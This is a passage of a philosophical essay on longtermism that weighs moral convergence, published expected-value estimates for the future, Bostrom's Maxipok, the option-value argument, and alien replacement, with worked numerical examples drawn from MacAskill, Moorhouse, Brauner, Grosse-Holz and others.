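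Even when many people share power, their decision rules can leave a minority with no say. A majority could ban something it cares little about, even if the minority considers it the most valuable thing in the world. The timing of a bargain may matter too. People who still lack ordinary comforts may happily give up their claim to distant galaxies to get those comforts. Once they are so rich that galaxies are all they still want, they will demand much more in return.

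### Good outcomes that nobody aimed at

A civilization might do what the moral truth recommends even if nobody in it cared about that truth. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a ship whose crew have no interest in reaching an island but get paid only if they do their jobs. If the crew all work well enough, the ship still gets there. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention economic growth. The world became much richer because people tried to make themselves and their families rich, though hardly anyone was trying to make the whole world rich.

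If few possible futures are morally very good, we need to explain why people would reach one without trying to. The most promising explanation combines the view that the best future is the one with the most wellbeing with Rawlette's view that people feel the goodness of a good experience directly. If both are true, selfish people might keep looking for better experiences, recognise the best ones when they found them, and fill their lives with them.

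MacAskill and Moorhouse think these views have some merit but that nobody should be confident in either. Even if both are true, self-interest may not be enough. The best experiences may be possible only for minds very different from ours, just as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. A selfish person would have no reason to create such minds, or to create a trillion extra happy people she would never meet. She might also create servants with miserable lives if they were useful to her.

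Some things that are good in themselves may also be useful. Almost any civilization will want knowledge and impressive engineering, whatever its goals. If knowledge is valuable for its own sake, the future will contain a lot of value that nobody intended. But people who want something only because it is useful tend to stop once they have enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a woman who wants to own as many books as possible with a man who wants to be well read. He will buy some books, but she will end up with far more.

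If contented workers were more productive, the invented civilization would likewise have a reason to make its digital workers content, but only as content as the work required. It would have no reason to create more of them than it had work for. Useful things can also be bad in themselves. If pain were the most efficient way to train workers, the same indifference would lead the civilization to cause a great deal of it.

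Unintended good therefore seems quite likely, and it might make the future much better than the present. On an easygoing view, it might be nearly all the good that was possible, but on a fussy view it would be only a tiny part.

### What the published estimates measure

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that he thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. He had raised his estimate by the time he published the essay on convergence and compromise with Moorhouse in 2025. Some of its arguments, including the case for trade, moved him closer to 10%, and after analysing them in more depth he settled on 5–10%.

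This estimate is an average over all the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe this century, including those where a minority gets most of what it wants through trade and those where good things happen by accident. It therefore doesn't measure how likely an advanced civilization is to discover the moral truth and act on it. An expected value of 10% could mean a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of a worthless one, or it could mean that the future is certain to be a tenth as good as it could be. The estimate also doesn't assume moral realism, and it covers only humanity and whatever humanity creates, so it is weak evidence about a species from another planet.

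In the introduction to *Better Futures*, MacAskill also suggests that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, the expected value of the future is less than 10% of that of the best feasible one. He says these figures are close to his own views. "Surviving" here means avoiding any near-total loss of value, such as permanently losing control to AI, and not just extinction. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future as a whole would be 8% of that of the best feasible one.

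None of these numbers comes from a model. The toy model with five random factors gives a similar result, but only by coincidence. Its average future is worth about 6.5% of one that beats 99.9% of the others. With ten factors the figure would be about 2%, and nobody knows how many factors there are. MacAskill's own estimate rose at least fivefold because of philosophical arguments, without any new observations, and another good argument could change it by as much again.

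## What does the answer change about choices made now?

People who argue about what distant civilizations will believe are usually trying to decide what to do now. Someone who wants the far future to go well can work on helping humanity survive, for example by preventing engineered pandemics, or on improving the values and institutions that later generations inherit. If those generations will probably find the moral truth and follow it, the main task is to survive and leave them free to choose. If they probably won't, the values and institutions they inherit matter much more.

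### Survival or improvement

Suppose that a society has an 80% chance of surviving this century. If it survives and follows the moral truth, its future is worth 100. Any other future is worth 0, the same as extinction. The society can afford only one of two programmes. A survival programme would raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point, and an improvement programme would raise by one point the chance that survivors follow the truth. The table shows how much expected value each would add:

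| Chance that survivors follow the truth anyway | Survival programme | Improvement programme |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The improvement programme adds 0.8 in both cases, because it helps only if the society survives. But survival is worth nine times as much when the survivors will probably succeed. The two programmes differ more if each closes a tenth of the remaining gap instead of adding one point. In the hopeful case, the survival programme then adds 1.8 and the improvement programme 0.8. In the other case, they add 0.2 and 7.2.

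In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He defined existential catastrophe as the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A terrible tyranny that lasted forever would therefore count, even if humanity survived. But the rule gives no weight to anything that would make the future somewhat better or worse without ruining it.

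Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Maxipok with an example. Terrorists armed with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would eliminate this risk, but it would also reduce moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with *b* for doing nothing and *x* for acting. The action then adds:

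(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

Suppose *K*_b is 100 and there are no other risks. Maxipok still recommends the world government, even though it adds only 0.01 × 100 = 1 by preventing extinction and loses 1 × 5 = 5 by making everything afterwards worse.

Bostrom has suggested, as a defence, that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible path over time. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures anything that comes close enough. A civilization good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might then achieve 90%, and it would eventually outgrow the world government's faults. One reason to believe in such a pull is that civilizations may discover the moral truth and act on it. The essay argues, however, that an immortal dictator's society could be anything from terrible to wonderful, depending on what he wanted.

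In practice the two sides disagree less than this suggests. The essay's recommendations include requiring governments to reauthorise major treaties, temporarily banning the settlement of space, and preventing any one country or company from dominating advanced AI. Someone who trusts later generations should like these measures too, because they leave those generations freer to choose.

### Keeping the option open

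A future that goes wrong could be worse than extinction. If such a future is worth −20 instead of 0, the expected value for the society with a 10% chance of success is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−20) = −8, so helping that society survive looks harmful.

The usual reply is that extinction is permanent, while survivors can still change their minds. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) discusses this "option value" argument in terms of space settlement. If our descendants are wiser than us and see that settling space would do more harm than good, they can choose not to. Suppose that survivors in the example would always recognise a bad future and call it off, leaving a value of 0. Their expected future would then be worth 10 instead of −8. But if only a tenth of the failing civilizations would do this, the expected future would be worth −6.2,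 so the option would hardly help.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the second possibility is closer to the truth. To give up space for moral reasons, people would have to judge the matter better than we can, resist strong economic incentives and stop anyone else from leaving. People that wise and well coordinated would probably do a good job of settling space anyway. The worst futures are more likely to be controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not give up space. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, which gives a 90% chance that the future is worth between −0.9 and 0.9, the option is worth only 0.07. Rozendal (2019) adds in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* that a small group with the power to end a bad future could also end a good one.

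Brauner and Grosse-Holz still favour reducing extinction risk, for other reasons. They think later agents are far more likely to share the preferences we would have on reflection, or to want things we don't mind, than to want the exact opposite. Preventing pandemics and nuclear wars also prevents smaller disasters that could leave the survivors with worse values. They roughly estimate that this benefit is half as large as that of avoiding extinction.

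A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* observed that the argument works best for someone who is keeping her own options open. If paperclip makers delayed converting the universe into paperclips so they could reflect on whether to make them green or blue, nobody else would be reassured. More time to reflect is valuable only if reflection tends to lead to good conclusions and people act on them.

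Anthis objects that the argument is circular, because pessimists about the future doubt precisely that humanity will use its options well. He also objects that humanity may become unable to stop, for example once self-copying probes have left for other stars. He accepts that surviving civilizations can differ in more ways than extinct ones, which is some reason to prefer survival. The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who just assumes that our descendants will be wise. It doesn't apply to someone with independent reasons to expect this, such as the view that reasoning leads people to impartiality, but the whole argument then depends on those reasons.

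Anthis also scored the arguments for and against expecting human survival and expansion into space to be good overall, then combined his scores and other people's in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive.

These percentages show how often different ways of combining intuitive scores gave each kind of answer, not how likely the future is to be bad. Adding up Anthis's scores gives −7. Treating them as powers of two, so that an argument scored 10 counts for 512 times as much as one scored 1, gives an average of −410. Both results are negative, but their sizes mean very little. A convinced realist might score the argument from a discoverable moral reality much higher than Anthis does, and get a different total. Anthis tells readers to be very sceptical of all such estimates, including his.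 He concludes that improving the quality of the future should take priority over making it more populous.

### If others would take our place

Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because killing everyone would also destroy humanity's future. Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, argues that discovering intelligent aliens nearby should change this judgement. The galaxy would then probably contain billions of civilizations, and if humanity died out, another would settle the space we might have settled. A later species on Earth, perhaps descended from octopuses, could also replace us, and a delay of ten million years would hardly matter on this scale.

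William Kiely objected that humanity could soon create far more value in its own solar system than exists on Earth today. Killing everyone could therefore still be much worse than killing 99% of people, even if aliens eventually took everything else.

Tabarrok's argument also depends on how much value the replacements would create. One of his readers compared value to mathematics and thought aliens were as likely to discover it as we are. Another expected that, after reflection, humans would hold values closer to his own than aliens would. Suppose humanity's future would be worth 90 if we survived, and others would have a 50% chance of settling the same region if we died out. If they would do as well as we would, the expected loss from extinction is 90 − 0.5 × 90 = 45. If only humans can find the moral truth and the others would create nothing of value, the loss is the full 90. The survival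 of any one civilization therefore matters less if every civilization would discover the moral truth.

For pessimists, the chance that others would replace us can be a reason to want humanity to survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe Ana, who expects human expansion to be bad. They think she should expect expansion by others to be even worse, because the values she would hold on reflection probably depend partly on being human. Suppose the human future is worth −8 to her, expansion by others is worth −14, and others have a 50% chance of taking our place. Human extinction then has an expected value of −7, so human survival makes things worse by only 1. A realist need not accept this reasoning, since the values that come naturally to humans may be no closer to the moral truth than anyone else's.

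To replace humanity, the aliens must also survive the disaster that destroys it. Some of Tabarrok's readers pointed out that a hostile AI might destroy humanity and then spread through space, killing the aliens as well.

### Three scenarios

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three possibilities in their essay for Forethought. They use "convergence" to mean that, under good conditions, beings would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated by it.

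1. There is almost no convergence between beings with different preferences.
2. Humans generally converge with one another, but aliens and AIs generally don't converge with humans.
3. Convergence is broad, and includes at least a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that humans would converge only with one another. They argue that people should act mainly as if convergence were broad, because their best actions would do more good in that case than if there were almost no convergence. This is their reply to the worry that, with almost no convergence, it may seem you should seek power for yourself, since nobody else would make the future good by your standards.

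Suppose that a woman has a billionth of all power and there is almost no convergence. The future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth to her if she had all the power. By seeking power throughout her life, she might increase her share of power a hundredfold and raise the future's value to a millionth of what it would be worth to her if she had all the power.

Now suppose that convergence is broad, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that if it does, the future will be worth 10% of what it could be. If she raises the chance of survival by one in 100,000, she adds 0.00001 × 0.1, which is also a millionth. She would achieve about the same by adding slightly more than a millionth to the 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a lifetime's work could do better than this. That is a judgement, but not an extravagant one. If 10,000 people together reduced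 the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, each would reduce it by one in 100,000 on average.

The argument also depends on how likely broad convergence is. Suppose, for simplicity, that working for survival or improvement achieves something only if there is convergence, and that seeking power achieves something only if there isn't. If a lifetime's work for survival or improvement could add ten millionths, it would be the better choice as long as broad convergence was more than a tenth as likely as almost no convergence. If it could add only one millionth, broad convergence would have to be more likely than almost no convergence.

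The hundredfold increase matters even more. By the same arithmetic, someone who could gain a thousandth of all power, perhaps as a dictator or the head of a leading AI company, would secure 1% of the value she could get by controlling everything. That is 10,000 times as much as the woman in the example would secure. MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who can multiply their power enormously, so their calculation is least persuasive for the few people who might take control. They mention that there are probably other arguments against seeking power, and the case against those few people seeking it would have to rest on these.

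Even if we act as if convergence were broad, we still have reason to improve the future rather than trust our descendants to get everything right. With an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of what it could be, raising the future's value by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point, as in the second row of the table. If aliens would converge too, they might replace us if we died out, which reduces the value of human survival but not the value of making a surviving humanity better. Broad convergence does change which improvements are worth working for. Without convergence, you would want later generations to share your values, but with broad convergence it makes more sense to protect their freedom to reflect, since they may find out that you were wrong.

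MacAskill also has a more personal reason to focus on broad convergence, though the essay calls this reason "much more debatable". He thinks that if convergence is broad, he is much more likely, after reflection, to care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale. If there is almost none, he expects his preferences to stay closer to ordinary common sense, so less would be at stake for him.

The calculation needs some assumption of this kind because it treats a millionth of what the woman would get by controlling everything as equal to a millionth of the best future under broad convergence, and she might not value these equally. But we can't infer her preferences from MacAskill's. Tomasik, for example, wants to reduce suffering whatever the moral truth is, so he could care just as much about a trillion suffering minds in a universe without convergence. MacAskill is also predicting where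 his own reflection would lead if nothing pulled people towards the same view, and by his and Moorhouse's argument, it could then lead almost anywhere.
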